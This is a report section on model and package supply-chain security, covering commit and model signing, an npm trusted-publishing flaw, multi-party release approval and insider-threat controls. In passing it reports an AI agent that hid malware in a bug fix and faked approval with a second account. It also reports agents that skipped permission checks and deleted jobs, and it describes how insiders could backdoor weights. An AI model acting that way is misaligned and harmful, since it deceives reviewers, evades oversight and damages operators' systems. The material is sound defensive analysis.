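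People signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits on Hugging Face in 2023, and the site marked 296 of those signatures as valid, or about one for every 6,800 commits. Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers could not find out why the other signatures failed, and users had to trust the site about the ones that passed. Even a valid signature covered only one change to a model. These figures predate the OpenSSF format for signing a whole model, which appeared in 2025.

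NVIDIA does much better, signing every model it publishes in NGC and marking each with a "Signed" badge. Its example shows the badge on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature establishes that NVIDIA published this copy, but not that the copy matches Meta's original.

PyPI has replaced its old signatures with attestations. Neither PyPI nor its users could verify many of the old signatures (PyPI, 2024), so PyPI now checks each attestation on upload and rejects any that fails. In 2025, 17 per cent of uploads included an attestation (PyPI, 2025).

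Newer figures for attestations vary widely because researchers count different packages. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) checked the latest file of each package on PyPI, npm, RubyGems and crates.io, the Rust registry, and found that between 2.0 and 6.6 per cent had an attestation or similar record. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found provenance on 51.4 per cent of popular npm packages and 25.9 per cent of randomly chosen ones, but included only packages with at least four releases since April 2024. Both results can be right, because many packages in the registries have not been updated for years. The figure for popular packages is closer to what developers encounter when they install well-known, active software.

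### What a signed commit shows

Signatures on source code are more common. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, searched 5.87 billion commits from public projects and found a signature on 17.59 per cent. He counted signatures without testing whether they were valid.

Many of these signatures come from GitHub rather than from developers, because GitHub signs a commit with its own key when someone edits a file or merges a change on its website. Mockus found that two shared platform keys accounted for 95.9 per cent of all pairings between an author and a signing key. About half of all authors had no personal key but had at least one commit signed by a platform, and only 0.74 per cent had a personal key.

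*On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma and Kancherla, 2025) examined five years of commits to 60 leading repositories, excluding those made by bots or through GitHub's website. GitHub marked about 10 per cent of the remaining commits as verified. The share was 28.35 per cent in security projects and 2.55 per cent in machine-learning projects, the lowest of the four fields. With 15 repositories per field, one large project could shift a field's figure considerably. Still, machine-learning code is part of the model supply chain, and its developers seem to sign very little of it by hand.

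A signature makes it harder to impersonate a developer. Git accepts any name and email address that the person making a commit enters, and in 2021 attackers pushed malicious changes to the source code of the programming language PHP under the names of real developers. A signature does not show that anyone reviewed the change, because developers sign commits before a reviewer sees them, and GitHub signs merges made on its website whether or not anyone read the code.

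A project can also require review and still publish code that skipped it. On 1 June 2026 attackers used a maintainer's account to publish more than 30 malicious npm packages under Red Hat's name. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that they put a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches, which are separate lines of development, and published from there without touching the protected main branch. npm's trusted publishing accepted the packages, and their provenance was valid. A survey that counted protected main branches would have missed this weakness, which was that the registry accepted releases from other branches.

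### Login protection, trusted publishing and release approval

By the end of 2025, more than 52 per cent of PyPI's active users had phishing-resistant two-factor login. PyPI now also asks users who still use one-time codes to confirm by email when they log in from a new device.

The figure is less encouraging for packages than for individuals, because an attacker needs only one account with permission to publish. If two maintainers each had an independent 52 per cent chance of being protected, both would be protected in only 27 per cent of pairs. The real share could be higher, because colleagues probably influence each other and maintainers of important packages may be more careful than average. PyPI's figure also counts people who have set up a strong method, whether or not their accounts would still accept a weaker one.

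More than 50,000 PyPI projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025. PyPI already had over 520,000 projects in April 2024, so this is probably fewer than one in ten. These projects upload more often than average, since trusted publishing accounted for more than 20 per cent of the year's uploads. But a project can adopt trusted publishing and still allow the old upload method, as axios did, so the number of projects that accept releases only from their pipeline must be smaller.

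npm introduced an approval step of its own in May 2026. With staged publishing, a new version waits until someone approves it with a second login factor. This is optional, and GitHub gives no figure for how many packages use it. It should stop a thief who has only a token. GitHub's description does not require the approver to be a different person from the one who started the release, so a package with one maintainer can use it, but an attacker who controls that maintainer's computer may be able to complete both steps.

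### The npm trusted-publishing flaw

In 2026 the security firm Bloom Security found more than 1,500 npm packages that had adopted trusted publishing but that a stranger could still have taken over without stealing anything. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) describes the cause.

1. A maintainer told npm which GitHub repository and workflow file could publish the package. npm stored the repository's name.
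2. The maintainer later renamed, moved or deleted the repository, which freed the old name.
3. An attacker could create a new repository under that name and add a workflow file with the expected filename.
4. GitHub would give the attacker's workflow a genuine identity token, and npm would exchange it for permission to publish.

GitHub also gives every repository and owner a permanent number and includes both in the token, but npm did not check them. A release made this way would carry a valid provenance attestation. Software that compared only the repository name with those of earlier releases might find a match, so it would need to compare the permanent numbers too.

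Bloom tested the attack on its own package and reported it on 6 June. GitHub confirmed the problem three days later and announced a fix on 2 October. A new trusted-publishing arrangement now expires after 48 hours unless the project uses it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub did not say in its statement whether this also covers arrangements that projects had used before the change. Nobody knows whether attackers exploited the flaw.

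Together, the exposed packages had more than a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average, so most were obscure. An obscure package can still reach important machines as a dependency of something else, or because a program chose to install it. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that Bloom blocked a customer's AI agent when it tried to install one of the exposed packages.

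Nobody had revoked the old access, as with the unused publishing rights in the Mastra case. A project that renames or deletes a repository should also revoke that repository's right to publish.

### How often users check

The clearest figure for verification comes from Docker (2025), which reported that fewer than 0.05 per cent of downloads from Docker Hub used Content Trust, its built-in system for checking signatures. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no invalid signatures on the same registry.

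The number needs careful interpretation because Content Trust was off by default, few images had a signature to check, and the figure excludes people who used newer tools such as Sigstore's. It still shows that a well-made signature achieves little when checking is optional. Docker stopped investing in the system, whose underlying software no longer had maintainers, and has scheduled Content Trust's full shutdown for 8 December 2026.

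NVIDIA gives no figure for how many users verify its models. To verify one, a user has to install a separate program, download the model and its signature, fetch NVIDIA's certificate and run a command. Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions fetch the certificate from NGC, the same service that supplies the model, so an intruder who controlled NGC could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and the check might pass. A company can avoid this by saving the certificate once, confirming it through another channel and using the saved copy afterwards. Seeing the badge on NGC's website is not verification, because the user is still trusting the website.

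The program pnpm, an alternative way to install npm packages, can automatically refuse a version that has weaker publishing evidence than an earlier one, for instance if previous releases had provenance and this one has none. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned this setting on. The setting acts on what a publisher has signed, though this is not the same as checking a signature.

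The setting also blocks some ordinary installations. Santos-Grueiro tried to install the latest versions of 1,000 popular packages with it on, and 16 installations failed. For 997 recently updated packages, 76 failed. A security fix that a maintainer had published by hand in 2023, for an old version of the package semver, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages.

Developers respond to such failures by making exceptions, and 37.1 per cent of the repositories that used the setting had at least one. An exception for one exact version does little harm, but 290 repositories exempted whole packages. A developer who exempted all of axios because pnpm had blocked the maintainers' genuine version 0.30.3 would also have allowed the attackers' 0.30.4.

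### Why signing and checking remain difficult

Keyless signing removes the expired and missing keys that caused many older signatures to fail. In *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability*, Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) examined the problems that arise instead. They collected about 3,900 discussions, dated November 2021 to November 2025, from the public GitHub pages of five signing systems: Sigstore, OpenPubKey, HashiCorp Vault, Keyfactor and Notary v2. They classified each discussion by the kind of problem and the part of the system where it appeared.

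The most common complaints were about command-line tools, the rules for which signatures to accept, and verification. Reports fell substantially for several projects, rose for OpenPubKey, and showed no clear trend for Keyfactor. The study cannot give a failure rate because it counts only people who reported a problem, not everyone who tried to sign. A fall in complaints might mean a tool had improved, or that fewer people were using it.

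Kalu and colleagues' summary of earlier interview studies also suggests that keyless signing systems replace key management with configuration and coordination work. A keyless signature depends on a login provider, a certificate authority, a log and the signing program, often run by different operators. When a signature fails, the user has to work out whose part went wrong. A developer facing a deadline may find it quicker to turn the check off. Kalu and colleagues cite earlier research in which engineers worked around security procedures that were too complex.

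A good acceptance rule is hard to write. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that accepts a package only if the same identity signed it as last time. Among packages with at least two keyless signatures, the rule raised an alert at some point for 75.8 per cent. Most were false alarms, because the identity in the certificate includes the branch or version label that the release came from, which can change with every release. Ignoring that part reduced the share to 13.9 per cent, but a rule that ignores branches would also miss an attack like the one on Red Hat's packages. Santos-Grueiro suggests accepting any version label but still checking branch names for projects that release from maintenance branches. Few users would work this out for themselves, so the registry or the installing program should probably supply the rule.

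It can also be unclear who is responsible for checking. The publisher signs, the registry displays a badge, and the user may assume that one of them has dealt with security. Some code reviewers in the experiment by Braz and colleagues made a similar assumption about their coworkers. Maven Central and PyPI avoid part of this problem by giving the registry a specific task. Maven Central requires a signature, and PyPI refuses an attestation that fails its check. Neither rule makes the user's computer check the file again after download.

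Pressure to release quickly is harder to measure, because registry records show how a maintainer published a release but not why. One possible example is uuid, a package that generates unique identifiers. On 29 April 2026 its maintainers released a security fix for three older versions, two through their pipeline and one by hand. pnpm's setting blocked the manual release, and five days later the project released that version again through the pipeline. Maintainers have less reason to bypass their pipeline if it can publish fixes for old versions as easily as new ones.

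Outsiders also cannot always confirm that a package matches the source named in its provenance, the signed record of where it came from. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from their public source and compare the results with the published files. For npm packages without provenance, their automatic process completed about half of the rebuilds, and 52.9 per cent of those matched apart from harmless differences, which is about 27 per cent of these packages overall. For packages with provenance, the overall figure was about 53 per cent, but using the provenance record added only 1.5 percentage points. Projects that publish provenance seem to have tidier build processes anyway. Most of the mismatches the researchers investigated had innocent causes, such as a newer version of a build tool, so a mismatch is weak evidence of an attack.

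### Attacks that the checks would have caught

Santos-Grueiro also replayed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials between 2018 and 2026. pnpm's rule against weaker evidence would have flagged 17. The attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past the rule by using the access they already had to add their own evidence. Waiting one day before installing any new release would have kept out 36 of the 41, and waiting a week would have kept out 40.

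This is good evidence for a minimum release age, although the sample is biased in its favour. Researchers can replay only discovered attacks, and these malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A backdoor that went undetected for as long as the one in XZ Utils would have outlasted either waiting period.

A wider count of npm malware reports found that only 17.5 per cent of 1,654 attacked packages had published any provenance or used trusted publishing before the attack. For the rest, the rule had no earlier record to compare with new versions. The percentage is very uncertain because two large campaigns accounted for about half of the packages in that 17.5 per cent. Attackers also published 119 malicious versions through projects' own trusted publishers, and the rule would have flagged none of them.

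A stricter rule could reject every release that lacks evidence of an approved pipeline. In the replay, this would have stopped all 41 malicious releases, because none carried such evidence, but it would also have rejected 367 of 874 harmless releases (42 per cent) published around the same time. Few companies would tolerate that. The rule rejects fewer legitimate releases as more publishers sign, so low adoption is itself a reason why users don't verify. A company that takes its models only from NVIDIA's own releases in NGC can already require a signature while rejecting almost no legitimate releases, but the same rule would have rejected nearly everything on Hugging Face in 2023.

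## Standards and company disclosures: the controls organisations are told to use and say they use

Few users check signatures, so most of the protection has to come from the organisation that publishes the model. Standards bodies, governments and AI companies largely agree that, to limit the harm one person can do, the organisation should require several people to approve a release, give each account few permissions, and run an insider-threat programme. But their documents vary widely in how much detail they give about these controls, and two companies that both claim "two-person approval" may be stopping different attacks.

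### Designing multi-party approval

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls multi-party approval "dual authorization" in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. The catalogue has separate versions for privileged commands, changes to a system, deleting backups, and moving or deleting audit records. For system changes, both people should be skilled enough to judge whether the change correctly carries out what the organisation agreed, so a manager who approves a change without being able to check it does not meet the standard. The version for audit records would have been useful at LiteLLM, where the attackers deleted the records of their own jobs.

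An approval should specify the hash of the release's manifest, the version number, the destination and an expiry time. If approvers agree only to "version 4.2", someone can swap the weights afterwards. Without a destination, an attacker could use an approval for an internal test to justify a public release. Without an expiry time, someone could use an old approval to put a version with a known flaw back on the registry.

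The system also has to check that approvals come from different people, not just from different accounts. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes tests in July 2026 in which the UK AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access and removed their usual safeguards. One agent hid malware in a genuine bug fix that it proposed to an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. A rule that accepts approval from any two accounts is vulnerable to this trick. A company can prevent it by keeping a short list of eligible approvers, enrolling each one in person with a hardware security key, and excluding automated accounts and whoever requested the release.

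Approvers need separate devices, different managers and logins that no single administrator can reset to avoid the shared failures in the k-of-n calculation. Hiding the first approver's decision until the second has answered also helps.

The approval rule itself (the list of approvers, the number required and the length of any wait) needs the protection that LiteLLM's rule lacked. Organisations can keep it in a signed file outside the code-hosting site and require a larger group and a delay to change it.

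Emergencies need a procedure written in advance. NIST warns that dual authorisation creates a risk where public safety depends on an immediate response. For models, the most urgent step is usually withdrawing a bad release, which one person can do alone, as in gittuf's recovery procedure. Publishing a replacement should still take two people, or three to shorten the wait.

### Least privilege for people and programs

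Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* describes a design in which nobody has persistent access to critical production systems. An engineer who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and receives it for a limited time. This combines least privilege with two-person approval, but the coworker approves only the access itself. An engineer given access to fix a storage fault can also alter the weights stored there. A company that uses this design still needs a separate rule for changes and releases.

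Automated jobs need the same treatment. The job that builds a release needs to read source code and write its result to a holding area. The signing system needs to read that area and use the signing key, but does not need to download outside packages. The publishing job needs permission, lasting a few minutes, to upload one named model. If one job does all three, malware in one dependency can reach the signing key, as nearly happened in OpenAI's app-signing process.

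Anthropic lists several related controls in its February 2026 risk report. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and Anthropic rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials. The second control stops a thief from using a stolen token for those operations on their own computer, but neither control offers much protection against a trojan on an employee's approved machine.

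The company also limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments. At 100 megabits per second, for example, copying two terabytes of weights would take almost two days, which gives monitoring staff time to notice. The limit does not protect against sabotage or the theft of research secrets, which can be a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*.

Staff should also be able to revoke a token before it expires if it leaks, its owner changes jobs, or nobody has used it for some time. To make this possible, each token needs a recorded owner, purpose and end date. The inventory has to include publishing rights held by pipelines, which remain after the people who set them up have left. Standing administrator accounts need the closest attention, because their holders can restore any access that the other limits remove. Administrators can instead hold ordinary accounts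 and request higher rights for one task at a time, with a colleague's consent.

### What an insider-threat programme does

NIST's catalogue calls for an insider-threat programme with a team from several disciplines. Security staff can see unusual file access, human resources staff know who has resigned, and lawyers know what the company may lawfully examine.

The *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats*, from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University, is the most widely used guidance and draws on more than 3,000 incidents. These incidents are good evidence of how insiders have acted and which routine controls were missing. They are much weaker evidence for predicting who will become a threat, because they don't show how many loyal employees also had money trouble, argued with a manager or worked at odd hours. Like the public cases, they probably underrepresent sabotage.

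Vetting works better for checking facts, such as whether the person on the video call is the person named in the documents, than for judging personality. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* reports that deceitfulness and similar traits correlate with deliberate insider attacks, but advises against screening for them because applicants can hide them. It recommends that companies look after employees' wellbeing instead.

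In October 2024, Anthropic described plans to plant fake model weights that would trigger an alert when anyone opened them (Anthropic, 2026). Monitoring decoys can produce few false alarms because employees have very few innocent reasons to copy files that no project uses, whereas they may have many to read real weights. Decoys still miss an insider who knows which files are real.

Colleagues often notice trouble before software detects it, but many will not report a friend they expect to be dismissed as a result. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* proposes that most reports should lead to help for the person reported, with clear rules on confidentiality. It cites a 2016 Carnegie Mellon study of positive incentives, which found fewer insider problems where employees felt their organisation supported them. The study's survey was small and could not establish that this support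 reduced the problems. Support is still worth offering because it benefits employees even if it prevents no attacks.

When someone leaves, the company should end all their access the same day and review what they did beforehand. CERT's cases suggest that people who steal intellectual property often do so shortly before leaving, and companies commonly review the last month or so. When the Google engineer Linwei Ding resigned, a 30-day review would have found the December uploads but missed more than 500 files he had finished copying nearly eight months earlier. For employees who could read the most sensitive files, the review should cover their whole period of access.

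### Law and voluntary guidance

Only some of the documents that describe these controls bind anyone.

| Document | Legal force for an AI company | Main provisions on approval and insiders |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | Usually voluntary; binding on US federal agencies | Dual authorisation for actions the organisation chooses; an insider-threat programme |
| SLSA | Voluntary | Isolated builds at the top build level; two people for every change at the top source level |
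| RAND's security levels | None; research | Fewer people with access to weights; insider-threat programmes |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but supports compliance with a binding law | Background checks, training on insiders, controlled access to unreleased weights |
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | A published account of how the developer protects unreleased weights |

NIST lets organisations choose controls from its catalogue and offers ready-made selections called baselines. No baseline includes the dual-authorisation controls, not even the one for high-impact systems. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from the high-impact baseline until a standard for AI data centres exists. This is sensible, but a company that adopted only that baseline would have no two-person rule.

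SLSA has separate scales for building software and for managing its source. Build level 1 requires a provenance record, which describes how the software was built. At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs that record. Level 3 requires that builds cannot interfere with one another and that developer-written build steps cannot access the secret used to sign the record. The source scale starts with version control, then adds a reliable history and enforced technical rules. Its fourth level requires two trusted people to agree to each change on a protected branch. A project with a high build level and a low source level can therefore have an accurate record of a secure build even if one person changed the code without anyone else's approval.

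RAND (2024) defined its security levels by the attackers each is meant to stop. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 3 criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND's list of urgent priorities included setting up insider-threat programmes and reducing the number of people with access to weights, and it found that frontier companies had not yet fully adopted the list. It based much of this on interviews with 32 experts, only two of whom specialised in insider threats. The levels cover only theft of weights, so a company could reach level 3 without showing that it would notice an employee altering a model.

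Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended the scheme to research ideas. They identified 44 ways to obtain such ideas, and the experts they consulted considered attacks through people highly feasible for attackers at every level. Level 3 of their scheme is the first to include formal insider-threat programmes, and they think companies can reach it without reorganising. Levels 4 and 5 add government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

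The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. The Code of Practice offers one way to meet that duty. Companies that sign it agree to set a security goal that covers insiders, check the backgrounds of staff and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights, and train people to recognise and report insider threats. Signatories may instead use other measures that achieve the same aims.

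SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", which covers sabotage as well as theft. Developers choose their own controls but must follow what they publish. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies how many approvers are required.

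Both sets of security duties concern unreleased weights, so they offer users little protection against someone who replaces a published model on the registry.

SB 53's duty to report incidents is also narrow. Unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A backdoor that an employee planted and a colleague found before it hurt anyone would not qualify on that ground. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed national rules under which theft or malicious modification of weights would count even if it caused no death or injury. These rules would give regulators their first regular evidence about insider attacks that caused no visible harm.

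### What AI companies disclose

Anthropic has published the most detail about two-person control. Under its October 2024 plans, an engineer who wanted access to weights had to respond to a prompt on a hardware device, give a reason and get another employee's approval. Anthropic listed two-party authorisation among the measures it introduced in May 2025 with ASL-3, its stronger tier of safeguards. Its February 2026 risk report still lists approval by a second employee among ten notable controls.

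On 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. The February report defines sophisticated insiders broadly, as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them.

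That definition seems to cover the people who use the two-person rule. Anthropic does not claim that the rule would stop them, so its stated protection is mainly against outsiders with a stolen login and employees with less access. A second approver may well deter some of the excluded people too, but customers should not read "two-party authorisation" as a promise that no engineer could steal or alter a model.

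*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* notes that Anthropic's policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which would include any at the cloud companies whose machines run its models. Staff at these companies may have physical or administrative access that Anthropic's approval rule does not cover.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends much stricter controls for the whole industry once AI can automate most AI research. Even insiders with the greatest access, up to the chief executive, should then be unable to use models for catastrophic harm. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says models could plausibly reach this point as early as the start of 2027. The roadmap's target date for a broad hardening of the company's internal systems is 1 July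 2027, so models could reach this point before that work is complete.

OpenAI gave its clearest public description of the control in a June 2024 post about its research infrastructure, where it said that access to storage containing model weights required approval from more than one party and expired after a set time. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on security risk, and OpenAI (2026) presents the document as an explanation of how its practices fit the California law and the EU Code.

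OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes how the company decides whether a model has adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, company leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. This process assesses the model in general, so the company still needs a separate check to confirm that the file it publishes is the one that was assessed.

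Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the third company policy of this kind. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, the April 2026 version introduced "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's level 2. The commentary is favourable about the higher standard but describes the new governance section as thin. Google has elsewhere described an internal system that checks whether production software came from reviewed code before letting it run, which is closer to a release control than to a rule about who may read weights.

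LiteLLM, a much smaller company, has published the most detailed description of a release-approval rule, including which device had to confirm a release. It published most of these details to explain how attackers got around the rule, which gives other companies a reason to disclose less.

### What outsiders have checked

Outsiders have examined parts of these arrangements, but rarely the approval controls. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about those risks. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed.

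According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review for the August 2026 risk report but had not done so. The August report lists ten security controls, and Anthropic removed its caveats on six of them from the public version without identifying which six. In February, it had already withheld a note attached to the two-person rule. Some secrecy is reasonable because the missing text might help an attacker, but readers cannot tell whether the withheld exceptions are small or large.

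Outsiders have tried to estimate companies' overall security. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on level 5 security, thought most frontier companies were finishing RAND's level 2 and moving towards level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* later put them at roughly level 3. Both estimates are informed guesses rather than audit findings. One remedy would be for companies to give details to a regulator instead of the public, as IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* suggests for indicators of insider threats.

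### One release, step by step

The following procedure combines the controls for a company that publishes a model's weights. Two of the ten eligible approvers must approve each release.

1. An engineer requests a release. The build system collects the weights, tokenizer, template and settings, and computes h, the hash of their manifest.
2. A test team that did not train the model evaluates those exact files and puts h in its report.
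3. The system picks two approvers at random, excluding the engineer. One examines the training record and the other the test report. Each confirms by phone, on a number they already had, that the engineer made the request.
4. Each approver uses their own computer and hardware key to sign the same message m = (h, version, destination, expiry).
5. An isolated signing machine, which nobody uses for email or browsing, checks that two different people on the current list signed the same m. It hashes the files again and compares the result with h.
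6. The machine announces the pending release to all approvers and to a watcher who cannot publish. It then waits 24 hours, during which any of them can stop the release.
7. If nobody objects, the machine signs the manifest and records the signature in a public transparency log. The registry accepts uploads only from this machine's publishing identity.
8. The watcher compares the release calendar, the log and the files on the registry.

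Any change to the rules takes signatures from three of five separate keyholders and a wait of its own.

Attackers trick an engineer into installing a trojan through phishing, then use the engineer's laptop to request a release of altered weights. The altered files have a different hash, h′, which appears in no test report, so an approver who compares the files' hash with the one in the test report will refuse the release. The phone call gives the engineer a chance to say they requested nothing.

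If the attackers control an approver's laptop instead, they can display the genuine hash while the approver's key signs a message containing h′. The second approver, on a clean machine, signs a message containing h, so the signing machine receives two different messages and rejects both. To succeed, the attackers would need to control both approvers' computers, or control one approver's computer and deceive the other approver, and avoid notice for a day.

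A hostile employee on the training team adds a backdoor before step 1. The build system hashes the backdoored weights, the test team tests them, and everyone approves the resulting hash, h, in good faith. The signature, log and waiting period all work correctly, but the model is still backdoored. Protection has to come earlier, from two-person review of training code and data, and from tests that the employee could not predict. Even these may miss a well-hidden trigger. The procedure still records who changed what, which may help investigators and deter anyone who expects an investigation.

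The same employee finds it harder to tamper with the files after the tests. Any change then alters the hash, and an approver can provide only one of the two signatures.

If attackers take over the administrator account that owns the company's code repositories, as they did at LiteLLM, they can switch off code review and start a build. But the signing machine does not take its rules from the code-hosting site, so it still requires two signatures from hardware keys that the company enrolled in person. Attackers cannot produce these signatures by resetting an approver's password.

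The attackers may do better with the registry's administrator account. If that account can upload files directly, they can replace the model without involving the signing machine, and only users who verify signatures would reject the file. The replacement would also leave no entry in the transparency log, so a watcher who read only the log would miss it. The watcher therefore also compares the registry's files with the log, and the registry has to refuse uploads that bypass the signing machine. If administrators can override this restriction, the company can detect the attack but not prevent it.

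### Delay, surveillance and collusion

Requiring two approvals and a day's wait can leave users exposed to a known flaw when a fix is urgent. The wait delays only publication, so training, testing and internal use can continue. An emergency procedure agreed beforehand covers withdrawals and urgent fixes without an improvised exception like the one LiteLLM made.

Delay is a stronger objection to strict controls on everyday work. Thiergart argues that government clearances take too long for AI companies and that extreme compartmentalisation would reduce their productivity too much. Anthropic has built prototype environments to test how much isolated systems would hinder its researchers. In May 2026 it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. A release procedure disrupts work much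 less because it affects a few files a month, and companies can adopt it without settling the argument about clearances.

Employees have good reason to worry about surveillance. Anthropic plans, by January 2027, to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by both people and AI systems. If a system monitored 2,000 employees, one of them hostile, and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the others, investigators would have to examine about 60 innocent people for one real insider. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* warns that extreme monitoring also damages trust and wellbeing, which could create some of the grievances it is meant to detect.

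Companies can address privacy concerns by monitoring critical assets more closely than people. They can log every use of a signing key, every change to the approval rules and every copy made of the weights without reading anyone's private messages or guessing at their finances. They can also require a second person's approval before an investigator looks at an individual's wider activity.

Organisations that exempt employees from monitoring should also limit their access. The August 2026 risk report describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks this was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. An employee may have a good reason to be exempt,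 but exempt employees should not be able to start agents on that cluster.

Monitoring can also frighten whistleblowers, because someone who collects evidence of wrongdoing may look like someone stealing documents. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who assess or manage critical safety risks, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report. Signatories to the EU Code promise not to retaliate against workers who take information about systemic risks to the authorities. In March 2026 Anthropic published a policy that widens reporting channels and allows informal enquiries about possible breaches of its safety policy.

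These protections work only if the insider-threat team cannot see who uses the channels. A company should run the channels on a separate system, send reports to people outside the management chain, and exclude contact with regulators from its alerts. Even then, SB 53's specific protections cover only some employees. An engineer outside the safety team who sees something wrong has to rely on more general employment law and may reasonably decide to keep quiet.

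NIST suggests rotating the duty of approving releases, which helps against two insiders who approve each other's releases. Random selection makes the rotation hard to predict. If two of the ten approvers are conspirators who can volunteer for any release, they can approve a bad one whenever they like. Random selection would pair them for one release in 45 on average. If they waited, they would still have about a 42 per cent chance of being paired at least once over 24 releases.

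Requiring a third approver means that two conspirators must deceive or recruit another person. Many companies will consider this too slow for ordinary releases, but they could reserve it for their most capable models and for changes to the rules. The third approver could come from another department or an outside organisation.
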